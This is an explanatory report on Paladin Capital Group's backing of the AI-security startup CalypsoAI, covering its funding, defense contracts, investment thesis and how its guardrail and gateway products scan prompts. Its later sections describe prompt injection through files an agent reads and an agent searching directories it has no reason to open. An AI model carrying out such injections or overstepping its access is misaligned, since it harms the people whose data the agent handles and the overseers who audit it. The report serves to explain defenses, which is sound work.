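# Paladin Capital Group's investment in CalypsoAI and its case for AI security

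## The two companies, the funding rounds and the partners

Paladin Capital Group is a venture capital firm in Washington, D.C., that buys stakes in young security-technology companies. Neil Serebryany founded CalypsoAI in 2018. It sold software for testing and protecting AI systems until the network company F5 bought it in 2025. Paladin first invested in CalypsoAI in March 2020 and led its two largest funding rounds, in 2020 and 2023.

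A venture firm raises money from outside investors, called limited partners, and invests it in private companies in exchange for shares. It makes its return when a larger company buys those companies or when they list on a stock exchange. Michael Steed founded Paladin in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, and the firm concentrates on dual-use technology, meaning products that sell both to governments or armed forces and to commercial customers. On June 1, 2022, Paladin Capital Group (2022) announced that it had closed its Cyber Fund II at $372 million, above its target of $250 million. That was a big fund for Paladin, whose funds have drawn over $1 billion in total commitments since 2001, according to Paladin Capital Group's *About Paladin Capital*.

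CalypsoAI was still small when Paladin found it. In July 2020 it had 17 employees and had been serving paying customers for about a year, mostly in the federal government and financial services, according to Axios' *AI security and ethics startup CalypsoAI lands $13 million in funding* (2020). Serebryany's biography at Category Visionaries, a business podcast, describes him as a former venture investor and civilian employee of the Defense Department. *Calypso AI*, Paladin Capital Group's portfolio entry for the company, lists the leadership's backgrounds as NASA, the armed forces, the military research agency DARPA and the intelligence research agency IARPA.

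CalypsoAI worked in AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack, misuse and data loss. Using AI to defend other computer systems is a different and older business, but people who sell either one tend to blur the two. In 2025, for instance, Paladin Capital Group supported its case for CalypsoAI with a forecast that "AI in cybersecurity" would be a $93.75 billion market by 2030, though that label normally covers the use of AI to defend other systems.

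CalypsoAI began with model validation, which means testing how a model performs under varied or hostile conditions before it is deployed. After ChatGPT appeared, the company turned to large language models and sold a gateway, software that all prompts and responses pass through on their way between users and models. A gateway can include guardrails, which are checks that flag, alter or block prompts or responses. The two most important kinds of attack here are prompt injection, which places text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Red teaming is attacking one's own system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. By 2025 CalypsoAI described its whole business as security at the inference layer, where a trained model receives inputs and returns outputs.

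### The money, in order

CalypsoAI took outside money at least four times.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other named investors | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 (seed) | $2.2 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| July 2020 (Series A) | $13 million | Paladin | Lockheed Martin Ventures, 8VC, Frontline Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Manta Ray Ventures, Pallas Ventures | Expansion abroad, above all in Europe; more business customers; product work |
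| June 2023 (Series A-1) | $23 million | Paladin | Lockheed Martin Ventures, Hakluyt Capital, Expeditions Fund, Auren Hoffman, Anne Wojcicki, Susan Wojcicki | Security products for language models; hiring; sales and marketing |
| April 2025 (contest investment) | $5 million | Crosspoint Capital Partners, alone | None | Research and development; faster product launches |

The seed round, a startup's first outside money, is the worst documented. Its date and amount come from Seedtable's *Calypso AI*, an entry in a startup database, which would be weak evidence on its own. But the amount is consistent with the total of $38.2 million that Paladin Capital Group said in June 2023 CalypsoAI had raised since its founding. Subtracting the later rounds of $23 million and $13 million leaves $2.2 million, the amount Seedtable gives. Empros Capital may have been a seed investor. The June 2023 announcement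 listed it among CalypsoAI's backers, but neither that announcement nor the one for the Series A named it as a participant in the round being announced. It could equally have been one of the unnamed participants in the Series A.

CalypsoAI's Series A, its first large round, became public on July 22, 2020. Paladin Capital Group's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Company CalypsoAI Announces $13 Million in Series A Funding* has the fullest list of participants. Paladin's portfolio entry dates its initial investment to March, four months earlier. Rounds often close in stages, which would explain the gap. Paladin invested more than two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. At the time, CalypsoAI's product was a testing tool for ordinary machine-learning models.

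The second big round came seven months after ChatGPT's release. The label "A-1" usually means a further sale of shares before a Series B. The same firm led again, so the largest check came from an investor that already owned part of the company and had a reason to keep it going. A new lead investor would have been stronger evidence of CalypsoAI's value. Neither announcement included a valuation.

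CalypsoAI's stated total funding was still $38.2 million in August 2024. A year later, *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (Kerravala, 2025) gave it as $43.2 million "over three rounds". The sum is right, because the extra $5 million is the Crosspoint investment of April 2025, but the number of rounds is off by one if the seed money and the contest investment both count.

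### The contest investment

The Innovation Sandbox is a startup pitching competition at the RSA Conference, a large annual cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. Judges pick ten finalists, who each get three minutes on stage and then take questions. More than 200 companies applied in 2025, according to RSA Conference's *Finalists Announced for 20th Annual RSAC™ Innovation Sandbox Contest 2025* (2025). CalypsoAI reached the last two but lost to ProjectDiscovery, a maker of open-source tools for finding software flaws, according to RSA Conference's *ProjectDiscovery Named “Most Innovative Startup” at RSAC™ 2025 Conference Innovation Sandbox Contest* (2025).

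That year, for the first time, every finalist also got $5 million. CalypsoAI (2025) confirmed on April 8 that its $5 million came through this program and that Crosspoint, the private investment firm that owns the conference, was the only source. SecurityWeek's *RSA’s Innovation Sandbox* reports that, according to a spokeswoman, companies had to accept the money to be finalists.

The money came as an uncapped SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. Many SAFEs have a cap, a maximum company valuation used to calculate how many shares the investor gets, which protects the investor if the company's value jumps in the meantime. Crosspoint's had a discount instead. Thompson set out the final terms in *RSAC Innovation Sandbox Celebrates 20 Years* on February 3, 2025: 5% in the first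 90 days, 10% up to 180 days, 15% up to 270 days and 20% after that. With a 10% discount, $5 million buys shares that cost the new investors about $5.56 million, and with a 20% discount it buys shares that cost them $6.25 million.

Critics in the industry still saw the scheme as a way for Crosspoint to force its way into promising companies, according to The Record's *RSA Conference to invest $5 million in sandbox contest finalists*, and SecurityWeek raised the question of dilution, the shrinking of existing owners' shares when a company issues new ones. Hugh Thompson answered that nobody would set a valuation until the finalist's next professional round. He was not neutral, since he was both executive chairman of the conference and a managing partner of Crosspoint. But the terms were mild, and he had softened them after hearing from founders.

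The February changes also cut the cash-out amount to one times the investment. Crosspoint would be due this amount if a finalist was sold while the SAFE was outstanding. CalypsoAI agreed to be acquired about five months after the contest and announced no share sale in between. On those terms, Crosspoint was due its $5 million back, or somewhat more if the agreement also let it convert at the discount.

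CalypsoAI presented the investment as a sign of Crosspoint's "belief in our mission". That is a generous reading, because Crosspoint put the same sum into all ten finalists on the same terms, and a panel of judges had chosen them. The judges know the field, so their choice carries some weight as an opinion of the product, but the $5 million is almost no guide to what an investor thought CalypsoAI was worth.

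### What Paladin got by leading

A lead investor negotiates a round's terms and usually puts in the most money. By leading the Series A, Paladin got a seat on CalypsoAI's board for Mourad Yesayan, a Paladin managing director. Yesayan had joined Paladin in 2009 from a finance job at a listed industrial company, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Mourad Yesayan*, and was an investment lead for its cyber fund. He was still on CalypsoAI's board when F5 made its deal in September 2025.

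When it announced that sale, Paladin Capital Group said it had invested more than $27 million in CalypsoAI across the financing rounds. It has not said how much went into each round. If all of the money went into the two rounds that Paladin led, which raised $13 million and then $23 million in 2023, Paladin supplied at least three quarters of the combined $36 million. At least $14 million of the 2023 round would then have come from Paladin, making it the company's main source of cash by that point.

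In the same statement, Paladin called CalypsoAI the first investment from Cyber Fund II. The fund closed two years after the Series A, but venture firms commonly start investing as soon as the first commitments arrive. When Paladin announced the closing in 2022, it named Corellium, Nisos and Virtuoso as early investments from the fund and mentioned CalypsoAI only as part of its wider portfolio. The two accounts are compatible because Paladin gave those three companies only as examples. If the whole $27 million came from this fund, CalypsoAI took up about 7% of it, a large share for one small company.

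Paladin describes itself as an active investor that helps founders from the board. Its documented help to CalypsoAI consists of its investment and Yesayan's board seat. Paladin's government relationships may well have helped CalypsoAI reach federal customers too, but CalypsoAI already had some before the Series A, and none of the announcements credits Paladin with bringing in a particular one.

### What the other partners could bring

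Paladin's share leaves less than $9 million of the two rounds for the other investors, eleven named and some unnamed. If they were of much value to CalypsoAI, it was for their contacts and reputation.

Lockheed Martin Ventures, the investment arm of the largest American arms maker, took part in both rounds. Lockheed Martin describes a $1 billion fund that has backed more than 120 companies and offers them "strategic alignment" along with capital. Censer (2020), in *Lockheed Martin Ventures invests in series A round for CalypsoAI*, quoted the fund's head, Chris Moran, as saying that Lockheed wanted to "get access to certain types of AI technology". A startup selling to the military would naturally hope for a way into Lockheed's own programs in return. Paladin said in 2022 that the Air Force and the Navy used CalypsoAI's software, but it did not connect either customer with Lockheed. CalypsoAI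 had opened a laboratory near Washington for national-security work earlier in 2020, before the series A round closed.

Hakluyt Capital made the most specific offer. Its parent, Hakluyt, is a London advisory firm founded by former officers of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Firm Known for Discreet Advice Makes Move Into Silicon Valley* (2024). In December 2023, six months after CalypsoAI's round, Hakluyt Capital (2023) announced three early investments and promised to introduce potential customers, help with policy and regulation around the world, and connect companies with senior people in their industries. In the announcement, the heads of the other two companies, Interos and Viz.ai, said they had already benefited. CalypsoAI's founder, Serebryany, spoke of future help, saying Hakluyt's expertise "will be crucial for the next stages".

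The other investors' contributions can only be inferred. Expeditions Fund is a Warsaw firm that invests in early-stage dual-use technology, according to startup-map.berlin's *Expeditions Fund*. It has since become prominent enough in European defense that the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) increased its investment in the firm. Such an investor would have suited a company with European ambitions. Lightspeed is a large Silicon Valley venture firm whose name helps a startup recruit and raise money. 8VC, also a Series A investor, was co-founded by Joe Lonsdale and has the defense-software company Palantir in its portfolio, according to *Rilian raises $17.5 million to bring agentic AI to sovereign defence* (2026). Palantir later became CalypsoAI's best-known customer. 8VC may plausibly have introduced the two companies, but neither CalypsoAI nor Paladin mentioned an introduction when they named Palantir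 as a customer.

The three individual investors in the 2023 round were the entrepreneur Auren Hoffman, the 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki and her sister Susan, who had run YouTube. The Irish Times and others named them in reports of the round, and that publicity is the only identifiable benefit of their involvement.

### A new chief executive

On August 6, 2024, Donnchadh Casey replaced Serebryany as CalypsoAI's chief executive. Casey, an Irishman, had joined that February as chief operating officer, responsible for sales strategy and customers. Before that he was chief customer officer at Qualtrics, which sells software for surveying customers and employees. Serebryany stayed on the board. He said he was stepping down because the AI security industry had not existed when he started and the company had now built it, which made this "a natural transition point". The announcement gave no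 more specific reason. Casey's background suggests that the board wanted someone who had sold software to large companies at scale.

The company shifted toward Dublin with Casey. It had registered an Irish entity in its first year, and in June 2023 it opened a Dublin office with a plan to reach 50 staff within two years. It reached that number about a year early, The Irish Times (2024) reported in October, and then planned to double its Dublin staff and make the city its joint headquarters with New York. Digitalisation World's *CalypsoAI opens global co-headquarters in Dublin* linked the move to demand from businesses in several industries.

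## Paladin's argument for securing AI in defense and business

Paladin has explained in public three times why it backed CalypsoAI: in the Series A announcement of July 2020, in an essay after the 2023 round, and in a post about the startup contest of 2025. The vocabulary changed a lot in five years, but the argument underneath is much the same. It goes roughly like this:

1. Government agencies and companies will use AI for more and more of their important work.
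2. Every AI system they add gives attackers something new to attack, and it can fail or leak data in unfamiliar ways.
3. Cautious organizations will hold back from AI, or ban it, unless they can test it, monitor it and audit what it did.
4. Existing security products do not do this, so organizations will buy separate tools for AI, as they once did for web applications.

An investor in a startup also has to believe that a young, specialized company will sell those tools before a bigger one does.

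Paladin owned part of CalypsoAI each time it made this case, and it stood to profit if customers and buyers were persuaded. Each step of the argument may still be true, but each needs independent evidence. The step from worrying about AI's risks to needing separate security tools needs it most, because a bank can accept everything before that step and still buy its protection from the company that sold it the model.

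### What changed between 2020 and 2025

In the Series A announcement, Paladin Capital Group said AI was moving into critical systems before teams knew how to validate, monitor or secure it. It said these gaps would either make AI fail or "prevent broad adoption by security and compliance conscious organizations". CalypsoAI offered stress tests, performance monitoring and defenses against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The announcement contains no figures or mention of language models, data leaks or agents.

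Paladin Capital Group's 2023 essay, *Enabling safe and confident use of large language models and generative AI*, came out after people had started using ChatGPT at work. By then, the main worries were that employees would leak sensitive data through language models and that the models would give wrong answers. Paladin's strongest evidence was a set of companies that had banned chatbots because they didn't trust or control them. The essay also makes the comparison with web applications, though Paladin dates the idea to "several years ago".

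By 2025 the main worry was AI agents, which take actions on their own. Paladin Capital Group wrote that the world was "catching up to a reality we've long anticipated", in which "inference security will become the foundational technology for securing AI adoption".

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Models fail or come under attack in critical systems | Staff leak data to chatbots; answers are unreliable | Agents act on their own in important workflows |
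| Remedy | Testing, monitoring, accreditation | A gateway that flags and blocks prompts and responses | Watching and defending models and agents as they run |
| Evidence offered | None | Company bans; an estimate of generative AI's value | A survey of security chiefs; two market forecasts |

Paladin's claims of foresight are partly justified. In 2023 it said it had first invested because it expected AI to spread through companies and agencies and make security tools essential. The 2020 announcement supports that. It names both kinds of customer and contains a correct prediction that cautious organizations would hold back on AI, almost three years before Paladin could point to the ChatGPT bans.

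The 2025 claim is much harder to believe. The 2020 announcement mentions ongoing monitoring of models in use, which is related to inference security. But it doesn't suggest that protecting running models would matter more than testing them beforehand, and CalypsoAI's product at the time was mainly a testing tool. Paladin seems to have added the description "long anticipated" after the market had moved. The absence of the web-application comparison in 2020 proves little, because a press release is short and Paladin may well have used the comparison internally.

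In its early portfolio entry for CalypsoAI, Paladin Capital Group promised AI that was "robust, secure, ethical, unbiased, and compliant". Lockheed's Chris Moran also spoke of "responsible AI" in Paladin's fuller 2020 release. In its 2023 and 2025 posts, Paladin kept the word "responsible" in places but dropped bias and ethics.

### The defense half

Yesayan gave a different account of the original bet in a 2026 interview with Mergermarket, ION Analytics' deal-news service (*Cyber-focused Paladin Capital scores six 2025 exits*). "Our thesis was following demand signals inside the DoD," he said, referring to the Department of Defense. He said the US government was spending $5 billion a year on AI and machine learning in 2020 but putting only 5% of it into production, and that a key reason was a lack of trust in the models. "The same problem the government has, large enterprises have," he said.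 CalypsoAI turned to businesses when their employees began using chatbots without permission. Yesayan conceded that Paladin had been "ahead of our time" on business adoption in 2020.

Paladin was raising a new fund with a $300 million target when he said this, so it had an incentive to present a successful sale as proof of its thesis. Other factors could also explain Yesayan's 5% figure. Much defense AI spending goes to research that nobody expects to deploy soon, and procurement is slow even for trusted software.

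There was already evidence of demand for CalypsoAI's work when Paladin first invested in March 2020. The company had won two small military awards through the Small Business Innovation Research program, which federal agencies use to pay small companies for research and development. A Phase I award usually pays for a feasibility study, and a larger Phase II award pays for development.

| Agency | Start date | Value | Contract number | Work |
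|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | November 21, 2019 | $149,855 | N68335-20-F-0173 | Ways to test and certify models before deployment |
| Air Force | December 12, 2019 | $49,983 | FA8649-20-P-0283 | Finding weaknesses in the Air Force's own and vendors' models |
| Air Force | August 14, 2020 | $3,250,000 | FA8649-20-9-9065 | Adapting VESPR, CalypsoAI's testing product, to Air Force needs |
| Air Force | November 5, 2021 | $49,589 | FA8649-22-P-0366 | Testing models that read radar images |
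| Air Force | July 18, 2022 | $735,253 | FA8649-22-P-1088 | Measuring model performance with the National Air and Space Intelligence Center |

The figures come from the entries *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI*, *Secure AI* and *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions* in inKnowvation, a private database of federal award records. A second record for the Navy, HigherGov's *N6833520G1039*, covers a five-year ordering agreement. The Navy committed a total of $149,855 under the agreement, so it bought nothing more through it after the first study.

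The five awards total about $4.23 million, which fits Yesayan's statement that CalypsoAI earned "millions of dollars" from government. More than three quarters of that came from one Air Force award, which began three weeks after the Series A announcement. *Calypso AI Corporation*, inKnowvation's company profile, last edited in November 2021, puts revenue between $2.5 million and $5 million. The Air Force award averaged about $2.3 million a year over its 17 months, so it may have been half of CalypsoAI's income or more. The award funded research and adaptation, so it is weak evidence that military units would keep buying the product from their regular budgets.

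CalypsoAI's defense record also includes a much larger number, $249 million, which is easy to misread because it was a spending ceiling shared by 79 vendors. In February 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI office, asked for bids to test AI for the Defense Department and the rest of the government, with a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A year later Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin Portfolio Company CalypsoAI to Support $249 Million-Ceiling Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2022) put that ceiling in its headline. The contract was a blanket purchase agreement, which lets government offices order quickly from approved vendors but doesn't commit them to ordering anything, and Paladin's announcement named no orders. JAIC had approved the 79 vendors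 for up to $15 million each, as C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* (2022) also reported. CalypsoAI took part as a partner of two other contractors, Noblis and i3. Split evenly, the whole ceiling would have given each vendor about $3.2 million, which CalypsoAI would have had to share with its partners.

The agreement is stronger evidence for Paladin's argument than it is of revenue, because the Pentagon wanted AI testing enough to set up a dedicated way to buy it.

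The Department of Homeland Security was a customer too. CalypsoAI had tested the department's models for screening airport passengers, and in October 2022 it announced further work on models that look for banned items in X-rays of carry-on bags (CalypsoAI, 2022). It did not disclose the contract's value.

CalypsoAI built its business around national-security buyers. When it launched VESPR for them in June 2021, CalypsoAI (2021) credited existing customers in that field with "critical input". Its national-security laboratory near Washington, CalypsoAI Labs, also did contract work. The Air Force entry for 2022 names Future Tense LLC, which does business as CalypsoAI Labs. The founders' defense backgrounds were a selling point from the start, and the company added to that experience by recruiting advisers. Tony DeMartino became chair of its national security advisory board in June 2020, according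 to Pallas Advisors' *Tony DeMartino Joins Calypso AI* (2020). CalypsoAI later hired David Spirk, the Defense Department's former chief data officer, as an adviser. It also joined FedStart, a Palantir program for companies that want to sell software to the government, as Intelligence Community News reported.

So was it the same problem? At a general level, I think the record bears Yesayan out.

In its 2021 proposal to the Air Force, CalypsoAI pointed out that users have little insight into the models they buy from outside vendors. A bank that rents a chatbot has the same problem.

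CalypsoAI sold different products to agencies and businesses, however. Agencies paid it to test models, often ones that analyzed images, before anyone relied on them. Businesses wanted to control what their staff typed into chatbots, so CalypsoAI had to build a second product. Its expertise and reputation carried over from defense, but most of its government work did not. The inKnowvation profile lists no research award after 2022, although it would not show ordinary contracts or subcontracts.

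Yesayan's other example was Corellium, which simulates phones and other devices for security testing. It also began with government sales and then moved into the private sector, and its revenue grew tenfold to $16 million before it was sold in 2025. Yesayan picked these two successes himself from six exits, so they illustrate the method but are only weak evidence that it works.

### The numbers behind the business case

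Most of the figures Paladin cites don't measure demand for AI security. The $93.75 billion forecast is for the use of AI in security, and Paladin itself described it as demand for "AI-driven security solutions". The 2025 post also cites a Precedence Research forecast that total cybersecurity spending will grow from $268 billion to $878 billion by 2034. Paladin argued that AI would change where this money goes. That may be right, but the forecast doesn't separate out spending on protecting AI systems.

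In 2023 Paladin cited McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. This is a reason for companies to want AI, but Paladin did not estimate how much of that value companies give up because they lack security tools, or how much they would pay to get it back. Both figures would be needed to estimate the market for AI security from McKinsey's number.

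The 2025 post cites a relevant survey by Evanta, which runs networks for executives. Evanta found that 88% of chief information security officers were concerned about deploying AI securely and that 72% were unsure they could govern its use internally. But officers who are concerned won't necessarily buy a new product, and the percentages don't measure how many had a budget for one.

The ChatGPT bans are Paladin's best evidence because the companies gave up something useful. They support the claim that cautious organizations hold back from using AI, but they are much weaker evidence for separate security tools, since a company can also lift a ban when the model maker offers better terms. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, two months after Paladin's second big investment round in CalypsoAI, and promised not to train its models on those customers' data.

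### Built-in protection

The most serious objection to the thesis is that model makers and cloud companies can offer protections themselves. Model makers can train their models to resist attacks and can filter what goes in and out. Cloud companies can add similar checks to the services through which customers rent models. Because they already have the customers, they don't have to persuade anyone to install another product.

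In *The AI Tech Stack*, a June 2025 primer from Paladin's policy arm, the Paladin Global Institute, Walden and Lynch acknowledged that many organizations already benefit from cloud providers' security practices, which "can extend to AI systems". But they also recommended AI gateways against prompt injection, so they evidently didn't think the cloud providers' protection was enough.

The usual reply is that large customers use many models and want one set of rules and one log for all of them, run by someone other than the models' suppliers. Paladin made a version of this point in 2023 when it stressed that CalypsoAI's gateway worked with language models of all types. The argument is good for a bank that uses three companies' models and answers to a regulator, but poor for a small firm with one supplier.

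Even where the reply works, it is an argument for independence from model makers, which large network and security companies also have. The web-application comparison also weakens Paladin's case, because although web application firewalls (filters that sit in front of websites) became a business of their own, the big cloud companies now sell them too. The case for an independent control survives the objection, but the case that a small specialist will earn much from it over the long run is much weaker.

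### From investment thesis to policy

Paladin used the institute's primers to take its argument to lawmakers and officials. The institute's stated mission is to combine research and advocacy with investing in technology. According to CSIS's *AI Competition and Security*, its president, Kemba Walden, had been acting national cyber director, and its senior director, Devin Lynch, had worked in the same White House office.

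In the 2025 primer, Walden and Lynch divide AI into five layers: data, models, infrastructure, applications and governance. Each has its own risks, such as poisoned training data in the data layer or prompt injection in the application layer, and a failure in one can spread to the others. They also separate two ideas that CalypsoAI's early pitch had mixed: AI security, which defends systems against attack and espionage, and responsible AI, which is about fairness, transparency and accountability.

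Walden and Lynch's priorities differ from those of Paladin's investment side. They call the data and model layers "of chief importance" and place prompt injection, the attack a gateway is meant to stop, in the application layer. That same spring, Paladin had called inference security the foundational technology. This difference makes the primer more believable as analysis but less useful as support for CalypsoAI.

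Paladin Global Institute went further in *The Governance Layer*, published in June 2026. The institute wants high-risk models to pass standard tests before deployment, and operators to monitor them afterward and report serious incidents. For agents, it asks for audit trails and automatic detection of agents that cross set limits. It also wants Congress to fund a federal AI center that would review incidents much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

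In 2020 the argument was that cautious organizations would demand testing and monitoring voluntarily. In 2026 the institute wants the law to require them for high-risk systems, which would create customers for the kind of company Paladin funds. Some of its other advice is less favorable to Paladin. The institute warns against relying too much on technical controls such as "kill switches", and it favors clear liability for those who develop, deploy or distribute AI, which could include companies that Paladin owns. It also argues that trust should rest on published tests and independent audits because developers' confidence in their own systems proves nothing, a standard that would also give little weight to a security vendor's claims about its own product.

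*Accountability and Governance Are the Foundations of Trust in AI* (Hoffman, 2026), a post on a Duke University site, endorsed the 2026 primer's main recommendations. But David Hoffman disclosed that he had reviewed the first primer and that he sits on the advisory board of a cybersecurity program Paladin funds, so his endorsement is weaker evidence than one from someone with no ties to Paladin.

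Paladin has applied the same reasoning to a new investment. In January 2026 Dam Secure announced a $4 million seed round led by Paladin, with a board seat for Yesayan. Dam Secure's customers write security rules in plain English, such as a requirement that customer data be encrypted in storage, and its software enforces them on AI-generated code. Co-founder Patrick Collins cited unnamed industry research that unconstrained language models introduce vulnerabilities in up to half of the code they generate.

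The pitch makes the familiar argument that businesses need a new tool because they are adopting AI quickly and it brings new flaws that old tools miss. Here, though, the tool would protect software that AI wrote, and the AI system itself may never be attacked. The objection about built-in protection is also at least as strong here, because the companies that sell coding models can check the code themselves.

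Dam Secure's round was much smaller than the $23 million CalypsoAI raised in 2023. The eleven AI companies that Paladin Capital Group lists in its portfolio also include some that help customers adopt AI, such as Mimica, which turns office processes into AI workflows. Yesayan told ION Analytics that in 2026 Paladin would look for tools to deploy agents securely and monitor them.

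## How CalypsoAI's products worked and how they changed

CalypsoAI went through three main products as it moved from testing models to guarding them in use. F5 then rebranded the technology.

### VESPR Validate

Paladin Capital Group dates VESPR Validate to 2020, the year before CalypsoAI announced VESPR's launch. A customer uploaded a trained model and some test data and got back a report on how the model performed, according to GovConWire. CalypsoAI's company profile on IARPA's website describes the tests VESPR ran. Some simulated common problems, such as bad weather or blurred images. Others checked whether the model leaked sensitive training data. VESPR also attacked the model, either with full knowledge of its inner workings or with access only to its outputs. CalypsoAI claimed a 60- to 80-fold improvement over manual testing but did not describe the comparison.

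Serebryany told VentureBeat, when discussing the baggage-screening work for the Department of Homeland Security, that CalypsoAI could test a model with only a subset of the data, and that much of the difficulty was identifying the exact conditions in which the customer meant to use the model. This kind of testing can fail when it misses some of those conditions. For example, a model may do well on every blurred image in the test set but badly on images from a new X-ray machine that nobody thought to include.

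The report also described a model at only one point in time. CalypsoAI advertised performance monitoring in 2020, but its IARPA profile, written after Moderator came out, still listed monitoring of running models as research in progress for VESPR.

### Moderator

Testing a model before staff use it doesn't stop them from pasting client files into it. On April 21, 2023, CalypsoAI launched a gateway called Moderator to address this problem (CalypsoAI, 2023). Moderator ran each prompt and response through scanners and kept a record. The scanners could look for sensitive data, source code or copyrighted text in prompts and for malicious code in responses, according to Intellyx's *CalypsoAI*, a short analyst's note. Administrators also got dashboards that broke down cost, content and use by person.

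CalypsoAI listed false answers among the risks Moderator addressed, but these are much harder for a scanner to detect than something with a recognizable form, such as a card number, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. CalypsoAI offered "human verification and sourcing capabilities" for false answers, which left much of the checking to people.

Customers could add scanners to make the checks broader and more sensitive, at the risk of blocking more harmless work. As a gateway, Moderator also checked only the traffic that passed through it, so it could not check what an employee typed into a chatbot on a personal phone.

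CalypsoAI separately launched a hosted service, the CalypsoAI Platform. DBTA's *CalypsoAI Introduces its SaaS-Based Security Platform for GenAI* described it as working with any model.

### The 2025 platform and the F5 names

By the time of the RSA contest, CalypsoAI was selling one platform with three parts. Inference Defend did the scanning and blocking, Inference Observe provided dashboards and audit trails, and Inference Red-Team attacked models and applications to find weaknesses. CalypsoAI's *Securing AI Where it Matters Most* said the platform would work with any language model and feed its alerts into the monitoring systems security teams already used.

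The most useful outside review was *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, by NSFOCUS, another security company. NSFOCUS thought the combination of products made sense but found that it fell short of CalypsoAI's claim to protect AI throughout its life cycle, because it didn't protect data preparation or model training. NSFOCUS also thought industries such as medicine and finance might need more specialized rules.

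F5 introduced AI Guardrails and AI Red Team on September 29, 2025, the day it announced it had completed the purchase (F5, 2025), and made them generally available on January 14, 2026 (F5, 2026). They are recognizably CalypsoAI's products. AI Guardrails does what Defend did and much of what Observe did, and in customer-hosted installations the address that receives text for scanning is still called the Moderator endpoint. Customers can use F5's hosted service or run the software on their own machines, even on networks with no outside connection.

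### One prompt, step by step

Suppose an employee at an insurance company asks a language model to draft a letter and pastes in a customer's name, Social Security number and claim history. With F5 AI Guardrails in place, roughly this happens:

1. **Identification.** The employee signs in through the company's login system, and the company's application or gateway sends the prompt to F5's scanning service with an access token. TrueFoundry's *F5 AI Security (CalypsoAI) Integration*, a guide for users of another company's gateway, recommends a token tied to one project, which determines which scanners run. Such a token identifies a project and not a person, so the gateway has to keep track of who is typing.
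2. **First scan.** F5's *Glossary* lists three kinds of custom scanner. Keyword scanners look for exact terms, and regular-expression scanners look for patterns, such as the digits of a Social Security number. The third kind uses generative AI to look for anything that fits a description. The pattern scanner should find the Social Security number easily, but the claim history has no fixed format and needs the AI scanner.
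3. **Decision.** Each guardrail runs in one of three modes, according to Red Hat, whose software can host the product. It can block the prompt, let it through but flag it for review, or mask the sensitive part and let the rest continue. Masking suits this case because the model can draft the letter without the number.
4. **The model's answer.** The model receives whatever got through and writes its reply.
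5. **Second scan.** The scanners check the reply before the employee sees it. NGINX's *Secure LLM traffic with F5 AI Guardrails*, a guide to using the product with F5's web-server software, shows why a second scan is needed. In its example, a request for a test Social Security number passes the first scan, and the second one withholds the answer.
6. **Log.** The system records the prompt, the scan results, the model's provider and the time. An identifier links the gateway's record to the scan in F5's console, where an analyst can see which rule fired. If the log keeps the original prompt, it now contains the customer's data too and needs protection of its own.

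The company also has to choose what happens when the scanning service doesn't respond. MuleSoft, the Salesforce business whose gateway can call F5's scanners, blocks the request by default ("fail closed") but lets customers choose to let it through ("fail open"). A bank would probably accept the interruption caused by blocking requests. Failing open keeps staff working but leaves the company without protection during an outage.

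NGINX blocks any prompt too large for the memory set aside to inspect it, so a long but harmless document can trigger an error. It also sends text unencrypted to a scanner running inside the customer's own computing cluster, unless an administrator sets up encryption.

### What changes when an agent calls tools

An agent asked for the same letter might look up the customer in a database, open the claim file and email the result. Each of these is a tool call, a request from the model for other software to do something. Checking only the first prompt and the last answer would miss most of what the agent does. The claim file is also a new input and could contain a prompt injection.

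F5 advertises that AI Guardrails can audit and block unauthorized tool calls and log an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. F5 calls the record of one agent session a "fingerprint". An investigator can use a fingerprint to see, for example, that an agent searched directories it had no reason to open.

In August 2026 F5 added controls over which tools an agent may use, as reported in Help Net Security's *F5 enhances AI Gateway to control AI costs, access, and security*. The controls cover tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software and data. The audit trail records which agent used a tool, when, and on whose behalf.

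Permissions are more predictable than scanners. If an agent isn't allowed to send email, the system blocks every attempt without having to interpret the message. But an agent that is allowed to send email can still send the wrong file, so the company needs both permissions and scanners.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A scanner that classifies prompts by meaning will sometimes be wrong, and harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones. For example, a company might handle 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, with a filter that catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative and are not measurements of F5's product.

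| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, which is under 9%. Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, that share would rise to just over 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

This also affects how to read the F1 score, which F5 uses to judge the guardrails that its AI Remediate feature generates. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that were real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that were flagged):

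F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the filter in the example would flag 95 of the harmful prompts and one of the harmless ones, for an F1 of about 97%. On the company's daily traffic, the same filter would have an F1 of about 16%. An F1 score is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what share of the prompts were harmful.

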